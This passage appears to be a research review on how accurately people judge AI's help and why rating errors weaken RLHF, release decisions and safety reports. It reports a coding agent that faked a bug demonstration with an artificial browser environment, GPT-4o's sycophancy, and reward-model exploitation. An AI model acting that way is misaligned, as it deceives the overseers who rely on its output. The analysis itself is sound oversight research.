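# Can people judge how much AI helps them? Mistaken self-assessment and human oversight of AI

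## Human feedback, self-assessment and calibration

In research on AI assistance, a self-assessment is a person's own estimate of how much an AI system helped them, or of how good the work they did with it is. AI companies now treat these estimates as evidence: they train models on users' ratings and cite staff surveys in safety reports. The accuracy of the estimates therefore matters for human oversight of AI as well as for productivity. A supervisor, in this context, is anyone whose judgement of an AI's work is used to accept, correct or rate it, or to train the system. This includes ordinary users as well as reviewers and paid raters.

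Amir Mostafavi, a California attorney, had ChatGPT "enhance" his briefs for an appeal, ran the result through three more chatbots (Claude, Gemini and Grok), and filed them. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated, and some of the cases did not exist, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025). Opposing counsel also missed the fabrications. The court's managing attorney, Mixon, recounts in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the court fined Mostafavi $10,000. According to CLM, an association for insurance claims and litigation professionals, Mostafavi said he had not known that AI could invent legal authorities and conceded that he had not read the briefs before filing them. He evidently believed the chatbots had improved and checked his work,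 but he would almost certainly have done better filing the original.

### Where these judgements enter oversight

When Mostafavi signed the brief, he was approving it as a reviewer, which is the most familiar way for people to control what an AI produces. Approval is only as good as the reading behind it, and there is a great deal to read. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the AI company they work for. By August 2026, its interactive AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Reviewers with that much to read have to choose what to check, and they may rely on other software to choose for them. This risks automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated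 system's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. Mostafavi's extra chatbots did not stop the fake quotations, and he believed the brief was fit to file.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic based its finding about the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate, partly because it doubted that people can accurately report what AI does for their own work.

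OpenAI uses satisfaction figures to help decide which models to release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that once a new version has passed its other checks, the company gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people. Staff then look at the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, which answers users prefer side by side, and how much people use the model.

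Developers also use ratings to train models. User feedback, such as a thumbs-up, comes from people using a product for their own purposes. They know what they wanted from the answer, but they have no rubric and may not check it. Annotator feedback comes from people whom a company pays to compare or rate outputs under instructions. They have a rubric, but because the task isn't their own, they may have no way to learn whether the answer would have worked. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of release for sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the update's training.

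### How ratings train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, score highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then trains it further on good answers written by people. But good answers are expensive to write, and there is no single right answer for qualities such as tone or politeness. People find it much easier to choose between two answers.

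Annotators therefore compare answers. In one example from PRISM, a public collection of such comparisons, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update, and added that political positions change and that the user might want to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more courteous. The data contain only the choice, so nobody can tell from this one comparison which of those qualities led to it.

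The developer then trains a reward model on many thousands of these choices. A reward model is a model trained on human judgements that scores outputs during training. Usually it is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the reward r. The standard assumption links scores to choices like this:

P(annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

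If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues point out that only differences between scores can be recovered from comparisons. Adding a hundred points to every score would leave all the predicted choices unchanged.

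In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is there because a language model optimised heavily for high scores can exploit flaws in the reward model.

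*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model stands in for human raters because their time is costly, and that developers can occasionally refine it with new comparisons of the updated model's answers. If annotators as a group tend to wrongly prefer confident answers, the reward model repeats that mistake across a vast number of answers that no person ever sees.

### The benefit of assistance and the error in judging it

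The benefit of AI assistance, b, is a supervisor's outcome with AI minus the outcome the same supervisor would have had without it. Outcomes are scored so that higher is better. For time, b is the number of minutes saved. The supervisor's self-assessed benefit is b + e, where e is the error. Someone who saved ten minutes but believes she saved forty has b = 10 and e = 30.

The definition doesn't specify whether to measure time, quality, learning or value, and the choice can change the answer. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates for the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Both estimates can be true, because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in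 an afternoon instead of weeks, but her project hardly needed one and she wouldn't have built it by hand. Measuring learning instead of performance with AI can even change the effect from positive to negative. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-knowledge, cites a field experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave students an AI tutor based on GPT-4. The students did 48% better in practice sessions while they had the tutor, and 17% worse than a control group in later exams without it.

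Whatever the outcome, nobody can observe b in a single case. Mostafavi used ChatGPT for his brief, so nobody can see the brief he would have filed without it. Repeating the job without AI would not reveal b, because the second attempt benefits from the first. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore used separate groups of people. One group predicted how long short tasks would take with and without a chatbot. Others did the tasks, randomly assigned to work with or without the chatbot. The first group predicted an average saving of 55.7 seconds, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds.

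The average error was therefore about 48 seconds. About 5 seconds came from overestimating the time needed to work alone, which people predicted would be 99 seconds and was actually 93.7. The other 43 came from underestimating the time needed with AI, which they predicted would be 43.3 seconds and was actually 86.2. In this study, at least, people estimated their own speed fairly well but were poor at estimating how long they would take with the chatbot. They made these predictions in advance, without having just done the tasks, so the results show the kind of error people make but not how large it is when they look back on finished work.

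Comparing random groups gives only the average b, so a person who wants to know their own b has to collect a lot of data. In *Where's the Shovelware?*, the programmer Judge (2025) describes how he had recently told someone that AI made him about 25% faster when he read about a METR trial in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. He then tested himself. According to his results, as quoted on the blog jmason.ie (2025), AI seemed to slow him down by a median of 21%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and he reckoned he would need another four months of records to learn whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down. Most supervisors will rely on their impression rather than collect this much data.

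A researcher can come close to fixing b beforehand when the AI does nothing. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told participants that an AI would watch them through their webcams and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them. No such system was running. In an experiment with 100 people, each of whom worked both with and without the supposed AI, participants rated their performance higher when they believed the AI was running. Their error rates did not differ significantly, so the higher ratings seem to reflect e without any b.

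However, b may be slightly above zero even for a sham AI. In a later study, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people with a fake AI did perform better and respond faster, even after the experimenters had told them to expect the AI to be bad. If belief alone can improve the work, the definition includes that gain even though no software produced it.

### What self-assessment is not

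Researchers also measure people's trust in AI, reliance on it, satisfaction and confidence, but these do not always match how much the AI helps them.

Trust is an expectation that the system will perform well. Koch describes a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers, in which people who trusted AI's abilities more reported thinking less critically when they used it. A worker can trust a tool in this way and still correctly say that it saves her no time.

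Reliance is a behaviour, measured by whether a person uses the system or follows its advice. Yu and colleagues offered participants a chatbot for tasks as simple as adding 27 and 56, or naming the colour that white and black make when mixed. On five such tasks, between 21% and 54% of participants used the chatbot, although almost nobody in a separate group had predicted using AI. A company that looked only at usage figures might conclude that these people benefited from the chatbot.

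Kosch and colleagues cite an earlier social media experiment in which Vaccaro and colleagues gave people controls for arranging their news feed. Although the controls did nothing, people who had them could be more satisfied with the experience.

Confidence is how sure a person is that a particular answer is right. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) had people solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT and, after each one, rate their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". If someone is certain of a right answer that she could have got alone, her confidence is sound and b is zero.

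People use metacognition, which means judging their own thinking, when they estimate how likely their answers are to be right. Psychologists assess these judgments, and other estimates, by their calibration, which is how closely they match what is measured. Koch gives the usual example. When a well-calibrated person says she is 70% sure of each of many answers, about 70% of them are correct.

### Average error and discrimination

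Calibration can fail in more than one way, and the type of failure determines which kinds of oversight suffer. Average error is how far estimates are above or below the truth overall. Discrimination is the ability to tell good cases from bad ones, whatever the average error. Fernandes and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between accuracy and what they call metacognitive sensitivity. A person who reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right has an average error of zero, but her confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers because it is the same for all of them.

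Suppose a company is choosing between two AI tools. Tool A saves users 10 minutes per task, and tool B saves 20. One group of users overestimates each tool's savings by 30 minutes. Another group overestimates A's savings by 30 minutes but B's by only 5, perhaps because A's output looks more finished.

| | True saving (minutes) | Estimate, same error for both tools | Estimate, different errors |
|---|---|---|---|
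| Tool A | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Tool B | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Average error | | 30 | 17.5 |

Users who add 30 minutes to every estimate greatly overestimate the benefit, but they still rank the tools correctly, giving A 40 minutes and B 50. The other users are closer to the truth on average but pick the wrong tool, because they give A 40 minutes and B only 25. The ranking reverses whenever the difference between the errors, e_A − e_B, is larger than the difference between the true benefits, b_B − b_A. In the last column, these differences are 25 minutes and 10 minutes.

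RLHF has this weakness. Comparisons reveal only differences in score, so an error that is the same for every answer cancels out, however large it is, but an error that differs between answers enters the reward model. If ten minutes of believed saving adds one point of reward, annotators who overestimate every answer equally see B ahead by one point and choose it 73% of the time. Annotators with the uneven error see A ahead by one and a half points and choose B only 18% of the time. Hiring a thousand more of them would only establish the wrong order more precisely. An A/B test compares two versions in much the same way and has the same problem.

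Staff surveys and approvals, by contrast, are often used to decide whether something meets a fixed threshold, such as whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous or a brief is good enough to file. An average error of 30 minutes, or its equivalent in another unit, can put the answer on the wrong side of that threshold even if the respondents would rank every model and every brief correctly. The errors of the first group of users in the table would be acceptable to a trainer, but not to a safety team that needed to know the real number of minutes.

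### The argument

These pieces combine into an argument that reliance on supervisors' judgements can corrupt oversight:

1. Supervisors misjudge the help they get.
2. The error varies with features of the output, such as how polished it is or how far it agrees with the supervisor.
3. Oversight uses these judgements, in training, release decisions, safety reports and approvals.
4. Nothing independent corrects the judgements in time.

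If all four hold, supervisors favor outputs that appear to help. When two outputs help equally, they choose the one with the larger e, and if e is large enough, they choose it over an output that helps more. This can happen without any intent by the model or laziness by the supervisors, as long as they keep selecting on b + e while believing that they are selecting on b.

Every premise is an empirical claim, and every one could be false.

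Supervisors would be judging AI's help accurately if their estimates matched controlled measurements, both in how much it helped and in how cases ranked from most to least helped. These measurements are essential because supervisors could agree with one another and all be making the same error. METR found its survey respondents' answers broadly consistent across questions, but wrote that it had little means of testing whether their perceptions matched reality.

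People might also misjudge the benefit in ways unrelated to how the output looks. A constant error cancels when they compare answers. Random error averages out over many comparisons, so developers would need more ratings but would end up with roughly the right result. Researchers could test this by taking equally beneficial answers and varying only their fluency (how easy they are to read or process) or how far they side with the reader. If the ratings didn't change, that would cast doubt on the second premise and therefore on most of the case against RLHF. The constant error would still affect surveys and approvals.

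Companies could collect users' ratings but give them little weight. OpenAI lists several things it tries to reward in training, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The less the final decision depends on people's impressions, the less it matters if those impressions are wrong.

The last premise concerns correction, which has to be both independent and in time. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes a video in which a coding agent appeared to reproduce a software bug. The video was convincing, but something about it bothered him, so he tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the demonstration. His check was independent because it did not rely on how good the video looked, and it was in time because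 he made it before acting on the result. If supervisors routinely made such checks, or had tests that made them, the last premise would be false, and the other three could all be true without much harm.

Mostafavi had more chatbots check his brief, and the court's independent check came only after he had filed it. Outside reviews of safety reports can also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 but covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

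## How much time AI saves, as believed and as measured

Time is easier to measure than anything else AI might improve, so it is the best test of whether supervisors misjudge the help they get. Researchers can time people's work with and without AI, then compare the measured savings with how much time the same people think they saved. Surprisingly few have done all of this. The best-known study that did is the METR trial that prompted Judge to start timing himself.

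### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and offer to improve). On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the project had about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Afterwards, the developers reported how long each task had taken, including any changes reviewers requested.

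Between February and June 2025, they finished 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. They were allowed to use AI on 136 of the tasks but not on the other 110. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

In one task, a developer had to fix a tool that splits text into sentences, because it treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned by coin flip to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes. To save the forecast 15 minutes, AI would have had to cut that time to 9 minutes.

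Developers worked both with and without AI, so the comparison doesn't depend on one group happening to be faster than another. They also listed their tasks before the coin flip, so the results couldn't favor AI just because it led them to write longer code or split one job into several. Either can inflate the measured benefit in studies that count lines of code or completed tasks.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. After the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. For a task that takes 100 minutes unaided, the figures work out as follows:

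| | Minutes with AI | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast beforehand | 76 | 24 |
| Believed afterwards | 80 | 20 |
| Measured | 119 | −19 |

So the benefit b was −19 minutes, the developers believed it was +20, and the error e was 39 minutes. The slowdown is not very certain, because its interval nearly reaches zero, but the overestimate is much more certain. Even at the favourable end of the interval, the task would have taken 102 minutes, and developers who believed it took 80 would have overestimated the time saved by 22 minutes.

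Experts outside the study predicted its result less accurately than the participants did. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%. These experts were not doing the tasks, so the experience of working with AI can't be the only cause of the mistake.

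### Why the developers were slower and did not notice

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. Several of the five concern the setting. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, the projects were large and complicated, and nobody had written down much of what a good change required. One developer mentioned a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, information that was not available to the model. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and when they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

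The remaining explanation is the developers' optimism. They did not have to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. If everyone had noticed that it was slowing them down and stopped, the effect would have been close to zero. They apparently kept using it because they thought it was helping. If that is right, their misjudgement was part of the cause of the lost time.

It is less clear why the developers didn't notice. The researchers labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks in detail. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reading its output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. People do seem to like tools that don't save them time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites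 an earlier study in which most participants preferred to work with Copilot, an AI that suggests code, although it didn't make them faster or more successful.

The trial had only sixteen developers, and the researchers warn that they have too little data to say with confidence which explanation applies to which tasks. The developers were also experts working on old, familiar, exacting projects, where one would least expect AI to help. Becker and colleagues accept this and say that their results are compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. These are good reasons not to generalise the slowdown, but they do less to explain why people who had worked on the same project for years misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

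Inexperience with the tools is a weaker objection. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI, and they did write 47% more lines of code per forecast hour. But those who thought their tasks had grown in scope were slowed less than the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if added work explained the slowdown. The measured times are also self-reported, but reporting how long a job took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken without AI, and the researchers could check the reports against screen recordings.

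The software engineer Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, praised the trial for using the best tools available at the time, when too many studies relied on older models. Better tools have since been released.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

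METR estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and newer, and the explanations for the 2025 slowdown would predict larger gains on those. Their estimated gain was smaller instead, but the intervals overlap so much that this may be chance.

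However, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the data an unreliable guide to AI's effect on productivity, mainly because of selection. Anyone in the trial had to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number of developers refused. The people missing from the data are therefore likely to be those who expected most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too.

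In a METR survey, between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI would save 10 minutes on six of them and 80 minutes on the other four, an average of 38 minutes per task. If she leaves those four out of the trial, it will measure an average saving of only 10 minutes. Random assignment can't correct this, because she excluded the four tasks before the rest were assigned.

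The size of the bias depends on whether developers can tell in advance which tasks AI will speed up. If they could not, the withheld tasks would be much like the rest, and leaving them out would not bias the results. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would be substantially quicker with AI. This suggests that developers can partly predict where AI will help, which supports METR's worry about the withheld tasks. The evidence is weak, because it comes from the same flawed dataset.

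Agents also make it hard to define how long a task takes. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for an hour while it runs, and then spends 15 minutes checking the result. The task took her 25 or 85 minutes, depending on how she counts, and if the other work was also a task in the trial, some minutes may be counted twice. Some developers told METR that this made it difficult to report their time. A smaller problem was that some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

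METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, and that developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) also found gains, using company records to compare 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity. The slowdown of early 2025 is not a good description of current tools.

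In November 2026, METR tried a design in which everyone gets AI, so nobody has a reason to refuse it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same piece of model-training code run faster, and were randomly assigned either the newer Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. This result measures how much better one model is than the other, but not how long anyone would have taken without AI.

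### Whether the gap in perception has lasted

People's estimates of how much AI helps them can become more accurate because the true benefit has changed, even if their judgment has not improved. The developers in the 2025 trial believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Ten of them returned for a second trial, which measured their saving at 18%. If they still believed the figure was 20%, they would have been almost exactly right without having become better at judging it. Their estimates may equally have risen as the tools improved. METR mentions that some developers report very high speed-ups, but it gives no average estimate to compare with the measured times. When METR published its survey of technical workers in May 2026, its own 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had collected both survey answers and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure.

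Repeated surveys don't make up for the lack of measured times. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) found that 69% of participants in both rounds of its survey thought AI reduced the time they spent on development tasks. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes surveys by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, even though AI improved a great deal in that time. Developers may have become more realistic, or they may have got used to AI and forgotten how long things used to take. The two groups of respondents may also have differed. There is no way to choose between these explanations without measuring how long the work takes.

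*Evolving with AI* (2026) compares people's beliefs with activity logs. Of the respondents, 82.3% said AI had increased their productivity. In the logs, the number of characters AI users typed rose by 587 a month on average, compared with 75 for non-users. This fits what the respondents said, but it doesn't show that AI users finished their work sooner, and people who take up AI may differ from those who don't.

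*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviews 167 productivity results from 45 papers on coding assistants. Results based on people's perceptions and those based on objective measures were both mostly positive for AI, but the objective results were less favorable. Of the 90 results based on perceptions, 71.1% were positive and 6.7% negative. Of the 77 based on objective measures, 54.5% were positive and 14.3% negative.

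Part of this difference comes from how researchers word their questions. Wittig and colleagues give the example of asking people whether they agree that "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". People can only disagree, whether the tool slowed them down or had no effect, so their answers don't distinguish between the two. The review also can't show that any particular person was wrong. It counts the direction of each result but ignores its size, several results can come from one paper, and the perceived and objective results often concern different people and different aspects of productivity. The difference is what one would expect if people tend to overestimate the benefit, but it could have other causes.

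### Simple tasks

The most direct evidence from 2026 comes from three studies of much smaller tasks, such as finding a spelling mistake or naming an Olympic medalist. Yu's group, based mainly at Stanford, ran them with 2,691 participants. In the second study, the predicted saving was 55.7 seconds and the measured saving was 7.5. On the easier versions of the tasks, people who used the chatbot were slower, taking 70.2 seconds on average compared with 60.2 for people working alone.

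Participants predicted saving only about 11 seconds when Yu and colleagues asked them to imagine getting help from another participant, described as highly intelligent. The large error therefore seems to be specific to AI.

People also overestimated how much mental effort the chatbot would save them, but for a different reason. They predicted that it would reduce their effort by 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, and the actual reduction was 0.62. They correctly predicted how little effort the task would take with AI, but overestimated how much it would take alone. The chatbot barely made the work faster, but it did make it feel somewhat easier, much as some of METR's developers reported.

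The forecasts and the timings came from mostly separate groups, with only 307 people in both, so the study cannot show how wrong any one person was.

Much of the result also came from using a chat window. Everyone in the AI group had to send at least one prompt before moving on, even to add two numbers. Writing prompts took 48.7 seconds per task on average, and reading and using the replies took another 37.6. In 41% of cases people copied the instructions into the chat, which on an easy task can take longer than doing the task. A spelling checker that works as people type would avoid almost all of this extra time. The people making predictions may have pictured a tool like that, or they may have forgotten to count the typing and reading. The 7.5-second figure comes from one chatbot on very short tasks, and it would be a mistake to apply it to an agent that works for an hour unattended.

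### Doctors and designers

Outside software, a randomised trial with 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested "ambient scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that one scribe, Nabla, cut the time physicians spent in their notes by 9.5%. Another, Microsoft's DAX, had no statistically significant effect, although Microsoft had advertised an average saving of five minutes per consultation. The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving per use may have been larger than these averages suggest.

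Lobentanzer cites a separate study that compared beliefs and outcomes in the same 252 physicians. In it, 86.5% thought that a scribe had reduced the time they spent on documentation. As a group they were probably right that scribes save some time, since every ten percentage points of extra use went with about 30 seconds less documentation time per scheduled hour. But there was no overall association between the reductions that physicians perceived and the changes in their logged time.

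This is a failure of discrimination, which would matter to a hospital that could afford scribes for only some of its staff. According to Lobentanzer, the actual time savings went mainly to physicians who had been slow at documentation before. A hospital could identify those physicians from its logs, but not by asking doctors whether the scribe had helped them.

The results are better in product design. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested Figma Make, a tool that edits app designs in response to written requests. They work for Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside research firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. Fifty designers and 50 product managers had to make three changes to a social media app: convert it to dark mode, add an option to a menu, and create a panel of comments that opens with a click. Half of each group,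 chosen at random, could use Figma Make. Moderators timed each task until the result matched a reference image.

The tool cut completion time by about 20% on average across the three tasks. Product managers saved the most time, nearly 23 minutes in total, or 35%. Designers saved seven and a half minutes by one calculation, which was barely statistically significant, and about three minutes by another, which was not significant.

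Participants also rated how easy each task was on a seven-point scale. Product managers who had the tool gave ratings more than a point higher than those without it, while designers' ratings hardly differed. The ratings therefore correctly indicated which group the tool helped more. But they measured only how easy a task felt, so we can't tell from them whether people thought they had saved 10 minutes or 40.

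The timings cover only tasks that people completed. Product managers with Figma Make were 38 percentage points more likely to finish the comments panel, the hardest of the three tasks. Those who finished only because they had the tool were probably slower than average, so the true time saving for product managers may be larger than the measured one. The tasks were also well defined, with a picture of the correct result, and much design work starts without one.

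### When people underestimate the gain

People sometimes underestimate AI's help. Lobentanzer cites an early trial of GitHub Copilot in which freelance developers each wrote the same basic web server. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster, but on average they estimated the gain at about 35%. If both figures are cuts in time, a job that would take 100 minutes without Copilot took 44, the developers believed it took about 65, and e was about −21 minutes. The interval around the 56% runs from 21% to 89%, so the size of the underestimate is uncertain.

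The design trial also found a possible mismatch between measured and perceived benefit. Designers who completed the comments panel with Figma Make finished almost eight minutes faster, a 26% saving, but did not rate the task as significantly easier. With 25 designers in each condition, the mismatch could be noise.

Lobentanzer attributes the contrast between the Copilot trial and METR's to the tasks. A small, self-contained program suits AI well, while an old project with a million lines of code did not suit the AI of early 2025. This explains why the measured effects differ so much, from a 56% gain to a 19% loss, but not why the beliefs differ so little. The Copilot group thought AI had saved them about 35% of their time, and METR's group thought 20%. People may start from a general opinion that AI saves a fair amount of time and adjust it too little for the task, which would lead them to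 overestimate weak help and underestimate strong help. Two trials with different people are not enough to establish this, but if it is right, underestimates should become more common as the tools improve.

### Which errors experience corrects

People are fairly good at judging how long work takes. In the 2025 trial, developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They could tell long tasks from short ones, even though they misjudged how AI would affect the time taken. People in the chatbot study predicted the time they would need alone almost perfectly on average. Experience should improve this kind of judgement, because everyone who finishes a task finds out roughly how long it took.

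Experience also seems to teach people something about where AI is useful. METR's developers said that it helped most with things they had not done before, and one estimated that it saved him three hours the first time he wrote a particular kind of script. The timings partly supported this, since the slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well. TFD's estimate from the second trial is a further hint that people can tell where AI helps. Someone who tries AI on different tasks can see it fail badly on some and succeed quickly on others without knowing how many minutes it saved.

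People have a poor record of judging how much AI helps overall. Developers in the 2025 trial expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after months of work they estimated that it had saved 20%. It had actually made them take 19% longer, so the experience corrected only 4 percentage points of a 43-point error. Each developer did about 15 tasks on average, some with AI and some without, but the tasks varied a lot in length, and a 19% difference is hard to notice in so few. Even Judge's careful records were too few to settle the question. Most people have less evidence still, because once they use AI for everything, they stop finding out how long the work takes without it.

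A little experience with a chatbot can make people worse at judging whether it saves time. In their third study, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with the chatbot and others do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it for two more easy ones. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, against 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although on these tasks people who chose the chatbot took about seven seconds longer. Nothing in the exercise would have shown participants this mistake. They rated their agreement on a seven-point scale, so the ratings show the direction of the change but not its size in seconds. They also gave the ratings within minutes of the first tasks, and the effect could fade.

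People can correctly report how much time AI saves them without knowing how much it takes from their colleagues. In a survey described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), technical staff reported how many hours their own AI tools had saved or lost them. Separately, 55% of the 299 people who answered said they had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. That time isn't subtracted from the savings of the colleagues who sent the material. Chen and Stratton found the same problem in company records, where code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision after firms adopted agents.

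## How well people judge the work they do with AI

People can time a task, but many never find out whether they did it correctly. Reviewers and raters still have to judge correctness whenever they approve a brief or prefer one answer to another. The most detailed evidence on how well people judge the correctness of work they do with AI comes from Fernandes and colleagues, whose participants used ChatGPT to solve logic problems from a law school admission test.

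### Twenty logic problems

In the first of two experiments, 246 people each worked through 20 multiple-choice problems, with ChatGPT beside the problem on the screen. In one problem, they read an argument that a lie detector is worthless against people who know they are lying, and chose which of five conclusions its author implied. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one prompt per problem, and could copy the whole question into the chat with a button. The model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, averaged 13.65 out of 20 when the researchers ran it on its own 100 times.

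Participants averaged 12.98 with ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues compared them with an earlier sample of 3,543 people, who averaged 9.45 on the same problems without AI. ChatGPT therefore seems to have added about three and a half points. Participants thought they had scored 16.50, also about three and a half points too high.

They were not much better at judging single answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. A statistic called the AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a participant was more confident of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence was no guide to which answers were right, and 1 means that the participant was always more confident of her right answers.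 The average AUC was 0.62, and for 36 of the 246 participants it was no better than chance.

This may be why participants did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone. To beat it, they had to overrule it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, which requires telling its wrong answers from its right ones. Just over half scored above ChatGPT's average, but someone who copied every answer could do that about half the time by luck. By their own accounts, 59% of participants relied heavily on ChatGPT, pasting in the questions and accepting its answers.

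Participants also estimated what they would have scored without AI. Their average estimate was 11.61, which implies they believed AI had added 4.9 points. The measured benefit was about 3.5 points, so the error in the benefit, e, was about 1.4 points, much less than the error in the score. Participants overestimated their scores both with ChatGPT and without it, and the two errors partly cancelled out. The estimate of e is rough because the people who worked without AI came from a different study.

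### The same error without AI

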